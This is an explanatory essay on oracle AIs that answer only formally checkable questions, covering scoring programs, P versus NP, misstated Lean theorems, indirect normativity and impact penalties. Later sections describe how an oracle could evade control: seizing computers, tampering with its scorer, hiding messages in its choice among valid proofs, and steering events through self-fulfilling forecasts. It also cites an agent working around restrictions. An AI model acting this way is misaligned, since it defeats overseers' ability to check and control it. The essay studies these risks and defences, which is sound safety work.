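# An AI that only answers formal questions: its use for science and technology, and whether it could help save the world

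## What is a formal question-answering AI, and why would anyone want one?

A formal question-answering AI is a hypothetical machine that can solve any problem stated exactly enough for a computer program to check or score the solution. It affects the world only through the solutions it gives. The idea is mainly a thought experiment about what very capable AI would be good for if people could use it without giving it any freedom to act. An early version appears in Paul Christiano's *Asking Precise Questions* (2011), a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early debate about the dangers of advanced AI took place. Christiano later became a leading researcher in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

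### The box

Christiano begins with a story by Isaac Asimov in which machines do all technical thinking and people only look for good questions to ask them. The post then describes a box "as smart as a million Einsteins" who cooperate effectively for a century each time somebody asks a question. Unlike Asimov's machines, which could handle loosely worded questions, the box solves only precisely specified problems.

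So a scientist could not hand over some data and say "analyze the result of this experiment", but could ask for the values of ten parameters that best explain the data, or for a short program that predicts the data. Similarly, a user could not ask for a program that plays the board game Go well, but could ask for one that beats a particular Go program, even when that opponent gets a nine-stone handicap (a large head start).

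What the permitted requests have in common is a test of success. Christiano puts this in general form: the user may supply any scoring program, and the box looks for an input that scores as well as it can. A scoring program takes a candidate answer and returns a number saying how good it is. If S is the scoring program and x a candidate, the box searches for an x that makes S(x) as large as possible. For the ten parameters, x is a list of ten numbers, and S might run the scientist's model with those numbers and return

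S(x) = −Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₓ(tᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is the measurement taken at time tᵢ and fₓ(tᵢ) is the model's prediction for that time. A perfect fit scores zero and anything worse scores below zero. (Squaring the errors is itself a choice. "Best explains" is not quite exact until somebody has picked a measure of fit.) For Go, x is a program, and S could play it against the chosen opponent a thousand times and return the share of games won. For a mathematical theorem, x is a proof in a formal language, and S is a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step.

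A formal question is one stated so exactly that a program can check or score any proposed answer. A clear definition is not always enough for this. One reader of the post objected that perfect play at Go is a well-specified concept. That is true, because the rules settle which positions are won and which are lost, but a direct test of whether a program plays perfectly would have to work through far more positions than any computer could visit. The user could instead ask for a fast program together with a formal proof that it plays perfectly, since a proof assistant could check the proof without playing any games.

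Other readers disagreed about what "precise" means. One suggested that a question is precise if it can go on the input tape of a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Another pointed out that such a tape holds a program, and asked how a program could be read as a question. There are at least two ways. The user can supply a scoring program and ask which input scores highest, or supply a computation that is sure to finish and ask what part of its final state will be. As one commenter noted, the two are equivalent with unlimited computing power. The scoring version works better when computing power is limited, because a box that runs out of time can still return the best candidate it has found, whereas a half-finished calculation may give no information about its result.

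Christiano asked what people would do with exactly one question, and what they would do with unlimited access. He expected little from a single question. A commenter observed that the user could combine a million questions into one by adding up their scores, so the main limitation is that the user can't ask follow-up questions. With unlimited access, people could use early answers to help them state later questions, including questions about things nobody can yet define precisely.

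### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

An oracle AI is an AI that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Christiano's box is a formal oracle, which is an oracle AI that accepts only formal questions.

People usually contrast an oracle with an agent, a system that chooses actions in the world to reach goals. A trading program that buys and sells shares on its own account is an agent, while an oracle would recommend a trade and leave a person to make it. The contrast matters because of side effects, meaning any effect of the system on the world other than the use people make of its answer. If an oracle took over other people's computers to answer a question more accurately, that would be a side effect, even if the answer was correct and welcome.

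Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into four types, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises for an online reading group. Everyday software offers a rough example of each. Bostrom suggests a calculator, a reader in Grace's group suggests a robot and a trading system, and Google Maps comes from the discussion of the next week's instalment, *Superintelligence 16* (2014).

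| Type | What it does | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards long-range goals | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Performs a function without a design that gives it goals to pursue | Google Maps |

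The categories of oracle, genie and tool overlap. Grace treats oracles as a kind of tool, or as a kind of genie if they contain a tightly constrained agent. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in another online reference work on AI alignment, classifies them as genies. One participant in the reading group thought even Google Maps could count as having a goal, the prosaic one of arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. Others replied that almost anything has a goal on that reading, and that the useful mark of a tool is that it does nothing until somebody asks.

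Bostrom also holds that each type could more or less do the work of the others. A genie ordered to write down an answer is working as an oracle, and someone who asks an oracle for a plan and follows it step by step gets much of what a genie would have provided. The types therefore differ more in how people might keep control of them than in what they could ultimately achieve.

A formal oracle is an oracle with a restricted subject matter. *From Superinelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, lists "domain limited" oracles among the variants and gives mathematics as the example. Limiting the subject restricts the questions but not the machinery that finds the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong, argued that a powerful oracle must have something like goals, because picking a correct answer out of the vast number of possible ones takes a strong process of selection. If he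 is right, a formal oracle could contain an agent, and its designers would need a way to limit what that agent does.

### The other oracle, and the chatbot

Computer scientists used the word "oracle" long before Bostrom did, and a reader commenting on Arbital's entry complains about the clash. In complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, an oracle is an imaginary black box that instantly solves one fixed problem or computes one fixed function, possibly one that no real computer could compute. Theorists assume such a box to ask what else would become easy if solving that problem took no time or memory. The box is never wrong, and nobody proposes to build it.

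Like this older device, the formal oracle takes exact inputs. But it is supposed to be a physical machine, so it uses time and electricity and may fail to find an answer that exists. It returns the best candidate it found, which may not be the best possible.

A formal oracle also differs from a chatbot, which takes requests and replies in ordinary language. If somebody asks a chatbot for career advice, no program can mark the reply right or wrong. The person has to judge it, and may mistake a persuasive bad answer for a good one. A formal oracle would reject the request unless somebody first wrote a program that scored careers. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that an all-knowing oracle limited to scorable questions was unlikely, and that powerful forecasters predicting the next symbol in a stream were much more likely. This was a good forecast of what companies would build first,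 since language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. But people could still use such a model as a formal oracle by sending each of its answers through a scoring program and discarding the failures.

Some machines take exact questions but give answers that a program cannot check. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering* uses a "math intuition module", which takes an exact mathematical statement and returns a probability that it is true. If the module returns 0.97 for an unproved theorem, no program can confirm that figure, so the user has to rely on the module's record on other questions. A program could check a proof if the module returned one instead, whatever the module's record.

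### Why the restriction appeals

The first attraction is that people could use answers from a machine they do not trust. Many problems are far easier to check than to solve. Finding two large prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number may take an enormous search, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. *From Superinelligence* notes that even an untrustworthy oracle might supply answers that are hard to find but easy for its controllers to verify. The user of a formal oracle mostly has to judge whether the scoring program is right, rather than whether the oracle is honest and competent, as they would with an adviser who speaks in ordinary language. Judging the scoring program can still be hard, because it checks only what it was written to test. A bridge design that passes every test of strength may still be ugly or cost too much to build.

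The second attraction is that the machine needs no power to act. It only has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs no bank account or robot arm and, in principle, no internet connection. In Grace's summary, Bostrom similarly suggests that anyone who plans to keep a genie under strong physical containment might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. A person then decides whether to use the answer.

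Relying on that person also has disadvantages. Grace notes that needing somebody present to give instructions and consent could make closely supervised systems slow enough to lose out to more autonomous ones. Bostrom warns that people could misuse even an oracle that works exactly as intended, and that it would give great power to whoever owned it.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012), a 26-page paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, was the first long study of oracle AI. It covers oracles in general, including ones that converse in ordinary language, and examines ways to measure an oracle's accuracy, confine it physically and program it to do nothing but answer. It also discusses the weaknesses a clever oracle might exploit to manipulate the people in charge. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but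 "still remains potentially dangerous". Restricting the questions to formal ones should remove part of that danger, since a proof or a list of ten numbers leaves less room for persuasion than a conversation does, but the restriction does not prevent misuse.

### "Saving the world"

A machine like this would obviously be useful to engineers and mathematicians. Readers of LessWrong also wanted to know whether it could help prevent an irrecoverable catastrophe, which many of them were worried about. This means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The survivors of an ordinary disaster, however terrible, can rebuild and take more care the next time, but an irrecoverable catastrophe would leave no such chance and would also take away whatever later generations would have had. Somebody who thinks such an event fairly likely will judge an invention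 largely by whether it changes the odds. In these discussions, "saving the world" means making such a catastrophe much less likely and keeping it that way.

The box especially interested these readers because many of them expected AI to cause a catastrophe. They feared a superintelligent agent, far more capable than any person, whose goals its makers had got wrong. A formal oracle seemed to offer the capability without the agent, so it was natural to ask whether people could use an oracle to protect themselves from such an agent. Christiano doubted that a single question could produce a "friendly AI", the forum's name for an AI that would be safe to have around, or solve any other real problem facing humanity. He left open what unlimited access to the box might do.

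One commenter claimed to get close to saving the world with a single question in two parts. The first part concerns P, roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. If the two classes are the same, the commenter would ask for the fastest possible method of solving SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a given logical formula true. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so a practical method would let ordinary computers answer many formal questions. If the classes differ, the box should instead supply a small, fast program that finds short formal proofs for a list of important theorems. A reply pointed out that even in the best case this produces a much weaker version of the box everyone already assumed. It might help somebody who could ask only one question, but it would add little for anyone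 with unlimited access.

The commenters then discussed whether even the full box would be enough to save the world. Nesov argued that it would not currently help with that and could easily help destroy the world, since technological progress makes irrecoverable mistakes easier. Another commenter thought it could help in many ways, such as with protein folding and modelling plasma containment, and expected it to design new technology too. Nesov agreed that these things would be useful but denied that they would amount to saving the world.

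## What can be asked in exact terms, and what cannot?

A formal oracle is most useful when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a delivery driver starts in one of 20 cities and has to visit the other 19 and return. The driver can visit them in any order, and each trip is as long as the same trip in reverse, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, round trips to compare. A computer that measured a billion trips a second would need almost two years to measure them all. But to check a claim that a particular trip is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, it only has to add up 20 distances. With 30 cities, the full search would take about 140 trillion years, while checking a trip would only require adding up 30 distances.

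Real route planners do much better than this because they rule out huge numbers of trips without measuring them, but the worst cases still slow them down enormously.

It is harder to check that a trip is the shortest of all. The user can get close by asking for a trip under 5,000 kilometres, then one under 2,500, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Thirty questions would pin down the shortest length to within 5 millimetres. But the user can check only the trips the box returns. If it returns none under 2,500 kilometres, either none exists or the box failed to find one.

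### P, NP and SAT

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some program solves every case of it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a program can check within the same kind of limit. "Is there a round trip under 5,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because the trip itself is the evidence.

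Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe the reverse is false, so that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not easy to find. In *Reasons to believe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave ten arguments for this. The first was that half a century of work had produced no fast method for any of the hardest problems in NP.

SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true, is one of those hardest problems. For the formula

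(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

one solution is a true, b false and c true, and anyone can check it bracket by bracket. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When a program translates another NP problem into SAT, the formula stays a manageable size. That goes for the round trips, and also for questions like "does this theorem have a proof of under a million symbols?"

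This is why the two-part question on *Asking Precise Questions* began with a request for a fast method for SAT, and moved to a method for finding short proofs only if P and NP differ. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, apparently wrote the question, judging by remarks in a later LessWrong thread, *The Friendly AI Game*.

Slepnev also asked for the power of n to be as small as possible. This matters because a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast in theory, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for an input of length ten. Gasarch explains in *If P=NP Then There Is a Program For SAT* that if P equals NP, people can already write down a SAT program that is fast in this sense, and he credits the idea to Levin. The program runs all possible programs side by side, gives later ones on the list a smaller share of the time, and tests whatever they print against the formula. If a fast SAT program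 exists, it is somewhere on the list, so the combination is slower only by a constant factor. But if the fast program is 1,000 bits long, that factor could be around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Gasarch calls the result completely impractical. So the box would have to supply a program that is fast in practice.

A reply to the second half of Slepnev's question raised a different objection, that the proofs might be so strange that nobody could understand them. Another commenter said this had already happened with the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. Automated provers did much of the work on the first proof, and it took about two years for someone to present a version that people could understand. Mathematicians mostly want to understand why a theorem is true, but a scoring program that accepts any valid proof doesn't measure whether the proof helps them do so.

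A separate LessWrong thread, *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, asked readers what they would do with a fast method for a restricted form of SAT that is just as hard. Some would settle famous conjectures or play the stock market. One commenter combined two kinds of question:

- Find a model of at most N bits that reproduces these observations to within a given error, in at most K steps.
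- Find a sequence of actions that, according to the model, produces outcome A within a given number of steps and with at least a given probability.

The first amounts to learning and the second to planning, so the commenter thought a fast SAT method would make it fairly easy to build a dangerous AI. A sceptic replied that somebody would still have to specify the outcome. I think both were right, since an outcome like "as many paperclips as possible" is much easier to specify than one people would want to live with. Another reader wanted to use the method to create a friendly AI, but admitted they didn't yet know all the steps.

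### Questions without a reachable answer

Some exact questions have answers that no machine could be sure of finding, such as whether a statement has a proof. The box can search for a proof with at most n symbols, but commenters in the 3-SAT thread pointed out that no formula gives how large n must be. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a statement of some length k that means "this statement has no proof shorter than f(k) symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, the statement is true and has no proof that short. It does have a very long proof, which checks that every shorter candidate fails.

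One commenter had no interest in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (then unproved) longer than 10,000 pages. Besides slow proofs, another obstacle is choosing axioms. A theorem with no short proof from the usual axioms may have a short one from stronger axioms, but another commenter knew of no way to make a computer choose good new axioms.

The box also cannot, in general, determine the shortest program for a task. To confirm that a 500-bit program is the shortest one that prints some file, it would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The user can get around this by adding a time limit, or by asking for the shortest program the box can find. But a time limit can change the answer. A very short program could find a proof of a hard theorem by trying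 every possible proof in turn, but this might take longer than the limit allows. The shortest program that finishes in time might then be one that just prints the finished proof.

The user also has to put the relevant facts about the world into the question, as data or as a simulation. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a commenter noted that a pure theorem prover with no information about the world could not work out how to make a lot of money, or translate a book into Finnish so that native speakers would like the result.

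Aaronson's *The NP genie* avoids some of this difficulty by letting people check the answers. The genie answers in at most 1,000 characters of plain English, and only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person. For example, it could give the location of the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 or sketch a proof for experts to complete. Aaronson also wanted the location of the Ark of the Covenant, but a commenter, Ernest Davis, asked how anyone would verify that the remains were the Ark.

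In the same discussion, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz raised the broader problem that people are bad at checking answers. If they ask for a plan that they will expect to stop climate change, they may get one that only sounds good. They could then ask whether any argument would convince them that the plan is terrible, but they could misjudge that argument too. Stephens-Davidowitz suspected that a hostile oracle of this kind would be far more likely to produce a dystopia than a utopia.

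### The formalisation gap

Flattery can't change a scoring program's result, but a person has to write the program and can make mistakes in specifying the goal. The formalisation gap is the difference between what people want and what they specify in their formal question.

Suppose a chemist wants a drug molecule that binds tightly to an enzyme. The scoring program can't run a laboratory test, so it uses a simulator. The candidate x lists the molecule's atoms and their positions beside the enzyme. S(x) is minus the energy that the simulator calculates, because tightly bound arrangements have low energy. For two atoms at distance r, the simulator uses a standard formula called the Buckingham potential:

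V(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The values A = 400,000, B = 3.5 and C = 5,000 are invented but plausible, with distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and energies in kilojoules per mole.

| Distance between the atoms | Energy from the formula | Real behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 ångströms | −1 | Weak attraction |
| 2 ångströms | +287 | Strong repulsion |
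| 0.5 ångströms | −250,000 | Extreme repulsion |

The last row is badly wrong because, as r shrinks, the repulsion term can never exceed A, while the attraction term grows without limit. Ordinary simulations rarely run into this problem, because atoms that start at sensible distances can't get past the repulsion in between. But the box can propose any positions. If a good drug scores about 50, an impossible molecule with two atoms almost on top of each other scores about 250,000. The box correctly returns the impossible molecule, because it is a far better answer to the question the chemist asked.

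The chemist could forbid distances below one ångström, but the next winner might depend on another error, perhaps in how the simulator treats water. Each score is a candidate's real merit plus the simulator's error, so a search for the highest score favours large errors as well as real merit. A simulator good enough to compare fifty ordinary molecules may therefore be useless for searching through 10⁶⁰ strange ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it.

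A respondent in *Asking Precise Questions* doubted that anyone could yet describe physical systems well enough to state the main problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology precisely, but expected the AI to solve many subproblems and speed up almost every field.

Mathematical scoring programs can have similar faults. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a formula for a quantity if the formula's value matches the quantity's known digits. Somebody could pass that test by copying the digits, so HorizonMath also uses a language model to reject such answers. Another benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, lost two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs were too likely to miss correct solutions.

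### Misstated theorems

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these faults. But it checks a proof of a formal statement, which somebody first has to translate from ordinary mathematics. When an AI does this, researchers call it autoformalisation.

A small slip can change what a formal statement means. By a basic theorem, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval reaches a maximum, meaning there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. Reversing the order of x and y gives "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", which is true of any function, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it without warning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), which uses the maximum theorem as its example, found that 19% of the statements a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis had changed in meaning.

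The best record of such errors comes from a public library of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, 1,642 of them open research problems. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), contributors have corrected 291 misstatements. Nearly half misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition, and another 35% overlooked how Lean represents mathematical objects. In one case the formal statement required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are zero, which is even. So no polynomial could meet the condition, and any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been true simply because there were none.

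AI systems have sometimes solved the wrong version of a problem. Many of the known cases involve questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website:

- Problem 918 asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. A draft required its smaller parts to need exactly a countable infinity of colours, where a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal had said at most that many. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped to expose the ambiguity.
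- Problem 728 was vaguely worded. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how a user named Barreto first settled one version with AI help, without knowing whether it was the intended one. After forum participants had agreed on the intended version, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument, and the AI prover Aristotle produced a formal proof the next day.
- Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. An AI disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on a second, and a third reading remained open when Adamczewski and Bloom wrote about it.

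The density problem came from a search through 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, nine of which the AI resolved. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that these nine belonged to seven problems, and that the AI had unambiguously settled only four.

Error rates vary a lot with the material. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a well-known set of school-level competition problems. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, and found that it made many more errors when the student's proof was wrong. A common reason was that the student's mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, could not be expressed in Lean, so the system corrected it without flagging the change.

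| Study | Material | Misstated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | School competition problems | About 40% |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | AI translations of graduate-level analysis | 19% |
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 statements, none of them open problems | At least 14% |
| *LeanSide* | Students' correct steps | 18 of 1,038 |
| *LeanSide* | Students' incorrect steps | 22 of 117 |

Many of these errors do little harm. Of the 14 in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, seven left a valid problem that was at least as hard, four made the statement impossible to prove, and only three weakened it.

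But errors that make a problem easier will be overrepresented among the problems an AI solves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems have become easy because they were misstated, and a prover solves 90% of those and 2% of the other 950. It will report 64 successes, and 45 of them will be worthless. Similarly, when AI provers go through the DeepMind library, people who inspect the results mostly find misstatements. A perfect formal oracle would settle all 1,000 problems, so only one success in twenty would be worthless. Greater power therefore makes a typical proof more trustworthy, whereas in the drug example it makes the winning molecule worse.

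An unnoticed misstatement can also spread. *Fyan* (2026) points out that a missed error goes into the library and every later proof that uses it inherits the wrong meaning, whereas a false alarm only leads to another round of translation. One defence is to look for loopholes. For *OpenFrontiers* (2026), one AI reviewer compared each of 200 formal statements with its source, and another looked for an easy proof or refutation. In the end, the reviewers found no serious faults, but they still found minor problems in 61 statements.

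### Defining human values indirectly

Requests for a good life or a good world are the hardest to formalise. One commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* proposed writing the most comprehensive possible quality-of-life score and asking the box for the steps that would maximise it over a lifetime. The reply was that this would require a precise description of the person's existence and of every available step, and a set of measures "whose blind optimization is good".

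Indirect normativity is an attempt to avoid writing such a list. It defines an AI's values as what somebody would value under ideal conditions. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for example, the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after idealised reflection. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, compares this approach to defining a number as the count of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line even though computing the number is hopeless.

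In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make the idea exact. His proposal specifies a mathematical model of one human brain and a simulated environment in which that person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a number) the person finally chooses. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

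The definition may be exact, but it does not give the user a program that could score plans in practice. To score one plan, a computer would have to simulate centuries of thought and predict what the plan would do to the world. A powerful AI might estimate the result without running the simulation, but then nobody could check the estimate. Easy checking was the main attraction of a formal oracle.

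*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that the proposal hides moral choices inside technical ones. Somebody has to decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even whether to include hunger is hard to decide. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, but knowing what hunger feels like is part of why people care about those who suffer from it. The simulated person might also settle on values that are only nearly right, and an AI that pursued them to the limit could produce something very different from a good world. The right values might be so compelling that almost anyone would eventually find them, but the post argues that this is too uncertain to bet the future on.

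Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, picks out the person in a different way. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, worked out the mathematics. In outline, the steps are:

1. A person receives a question as a file on a computer and later saves an answer as another file.
2. A mathematical procedure locates both files within a model of the whole world.
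3. The procedure replaces the question with a different one, leaves everything else unchanged, and follows the altered world forward.
4. It reads off the answer that the person would have saved.

The result is a function from questions to answers. It doesn't require a separate model of the person's brain, because the person is part of the modelled world. The new question could be what goal an AI should have, and the answer could include notes for another round, so that many short intervals add up to a long period of thought.

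The second step is fragile. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake expects the locating procedure to return "garbage" in the great majority of worlds, and hopes that the correct matches will outweigh the noise. QACI also does not specify whose answers to use, and it needs a model of the world instead of a model of one brain.

Another objection concerns blackmail. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong post, announced a serious problem with Christiano's proposal but withheld the details because the forum had banned the subject. From the replies, the general idea seems to be that an outside agent might use threats to make the AI abandon its intended goal. One commenter argued that any AI without a defence against blackmail would have this weakness, however its makers defined its values. Another expected the simulated people to notice the danger themselves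 and refuse to bargain until they understood it.

### Using answers to ask better questions

People with unlimited access to the box would not have to define everything at the start. A commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* recalled a Robert Sheckley story about an oracle that can answer anything, whose visitors learn only that asking a question properly requires knowing most of the answer. Someone disagreed, suggesting that people would eventually reach a point where answers to precise questions would be enough to extend the range of things they could describe precisely.

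One proposal in *The Friendly AI Game* shows how this might work for philosophy. A computer would search for short texts that a volunteer would find highly insightful, using a model of the volunteer's mind to turn insight, a vague quality, into a score. The volunteer and a research team would read the best 100,000 in random order, discuss them, update the model and repeat. In the 3-SAT thread, a sceptic worried that many of the texts would be "mindhacks", which manipulate the reader without offering real insight. The proposer replied that the length limit, the random order and the group discussion made the method no riskier than letting people think for themselves, since people can also mislead themselves.

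Mathematicians already use answers to improve their questions. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the original wording needed several extra conditions, and problems on Bloom's website are now regularly adjusted in response to such discoveries. Chemists could do something similar by asking the box for the molecule on which two independent simulators give the most different results, testing it in a laboratory, and correcting whichever simulator was wrong.

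Both methods depend on somebody recognising a bad answer. A mathematician can usually see that a trivial proof doesn't answer the intended question, and a chemist can test an answer by experiment. If a definition of human values were wrong, people would have to recognise the mistake from a description of the future it would lead to, before anyone acted on the definition.

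## Can its effects be confined to its answers?

A formal oracle could have side effects in three ways. It might do harm while it computes, such as by taking over other people's computers. It might choose among many correct answers based on what each would lead people to do. Or its answer might change what the user asked about, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank. Formal questions can prevent self-fulfilling answers, but they don't stop an oracle from seizing computers or choosing its answers strategically.

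In *The Friendly AI Game*, readers proposed goals for an AI and other readers explained how each goal would go wrong. One proposal was an AI that desired only to answer yes-or-no questions in a formal language. Another reader imagined asking it a hard question and being told that it would first have to turn the solar system into computers. Asking an exact question doesn't prevent this, because extra computers speed up almost any search. An oracle might also find it easier to tamper with the machine that runs the scoring program than to solve the problem. General-purpose AI agents already have milder side effects. Anthropic's *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

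A correct forecast can still steer events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. An oracle announces the chance that the next step will be to the right, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. The oracle could announce 75% whenever the marker is to the left of position 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. The marker would then drift to position 10 and hover there, even though every forecast was accurate.

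A theorem is true whether or not anyone reads its proof, so an oracle can't influence its truth by answering. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system can gain from controlling some quantity only if a chain of arrows leads from that quantity to the system's reward. When an oracle forecasts a share price, arrows run from its answer to the price and from the price to its reward, but when it proves a theorem, no arrow runs from its answer to the theorem's truth.

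A formal question can still be about the future. If the scoring program waits a month and compares a forecast with the actual share price, the question is exact, but the answer may be self-fulfilling. To avoid this, the scoring program must use only data that exist before the oracle answers.

### Choosing among correct answers

Suppose a proof has 100 places where two steps could come in either order. Then it has 2¹⁰⁰ valid versions, and Lean accepts them all. The oracle could hide a 100-bit message in its choice of version, enough to spell out 21 letters. In general, a choice among 2ᵏ valid answers can convey k bits.

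The oracle's choice among valid answers can matter even if nobody decodes a message from it. Suppose 1,024 molecules reach the score that a chemist requires, but the simulator doesn't model the liver. The oracle could pick the molecule that harms the liver most, using only ten bits of choice. An oracle with no preferences about the world would have no reason to pick that one. But nobody can yet confirm that a powerful system has no such preferences, so a cautious user would leave it few valid answers to choose from.

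For a theorem, the user can have a proof assistant check the proof and delete it unread. The user learns that the theorem is true but loses whatever understanding the proof might have offered. This doesn't work when the answer is a molecule, because nobody can use it without seeing it.

Another option is to fix a rule in advance that leaves exactly one right answer, such as "the shortest proof, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short". But the user can't easily check that the oracle has followed the rule, for the same reason that it is hard to check that a round trip is the shortest possible.

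Random tests get around this. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 how to cut a large set of solutions down to one without knowing any of them. For each test, the user writes the candidates in binary, picks about half of the digit positions at random and tosses a coin. A candidate passes if the number of ones in those positions is even (for heads) or odd (for tails). Each test rejects about half of the valid answers, so ten tests leave, on average, one of the 1,024 molecules, and a program can check it immediately. If none survives, the user draws new tests. The oracle could still pretend to find nothing until a draw favours the molecule it prefers. With ten draws, it would regain a little over three bits of influence over the answer.

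Forecasts that affect their own subject give the oracle a different kind of choice. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, so announcing 10% makes 10% correct, and announcing 90% makes 90% correct. Announcing 80% also works, but that result is unstable. An oracle that reports one of these numbers is therefore choosing the company's chance of success. Heitzig accepts that the oracle will influence events, since people consult it in order to act on its answers, but aims to remove the choice by having it report a range that follows from a fixed rule.

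In simple cases, the rule starts with the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, say 30%. It then calculates what the chance would become if the oracle announced 30%, then if it announced that result, and so on. If announcing p leads to a chance of 0.2 + 0.5p, the sequence runs 30%, 35%, 37.5% and approaches 40%, so the oracle reports "between 30% and 40%". Heitzig proves that the general rule always gives an answer, and that the answer is a single number if the announcement makes no difference. The answer may leave out some self-fulfilling numbers, such as 90%, because a sequence that starts at 30% may never get near them.

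### Penalising impact

Narrowing the choice of answers does nothing about what the oracle does while it computes. One proposal is to build a cost for large effects into the system's goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The system tries to maximize U. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u so that no amount of success can outweigh an enormous impact.

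Defining R is difficult, because everything the system does moves some atoms. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals, call an exact definition "elusive". Armstrong and Levinstein begin with a switch. A signal turns the AI on by passing through a noisy wire, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the AI can compare the actual world with one in which the signal never arrived. They then describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices in Shanghai. A system that took over the world would disturb many of these. If V is one combination of values for all the facts, and X means that the signal got through, then

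R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where the maximum runs over all combinations. The probabilities are the AI's own estimates, so unpredictable consequences don't count. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter and the choice of apricots happens to swing an election, its impact is still low.

Taken literally, this formula is too weak. With billions of facts, each exact combination is so unlikely that its probability may barely change, even if the AI spreads the probability across combinations that would never otherwise have occurred. Adding up the differences over all combinations would detect this.

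Choosing μ is also risky. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million harmless steps, the next might take the AI straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI.

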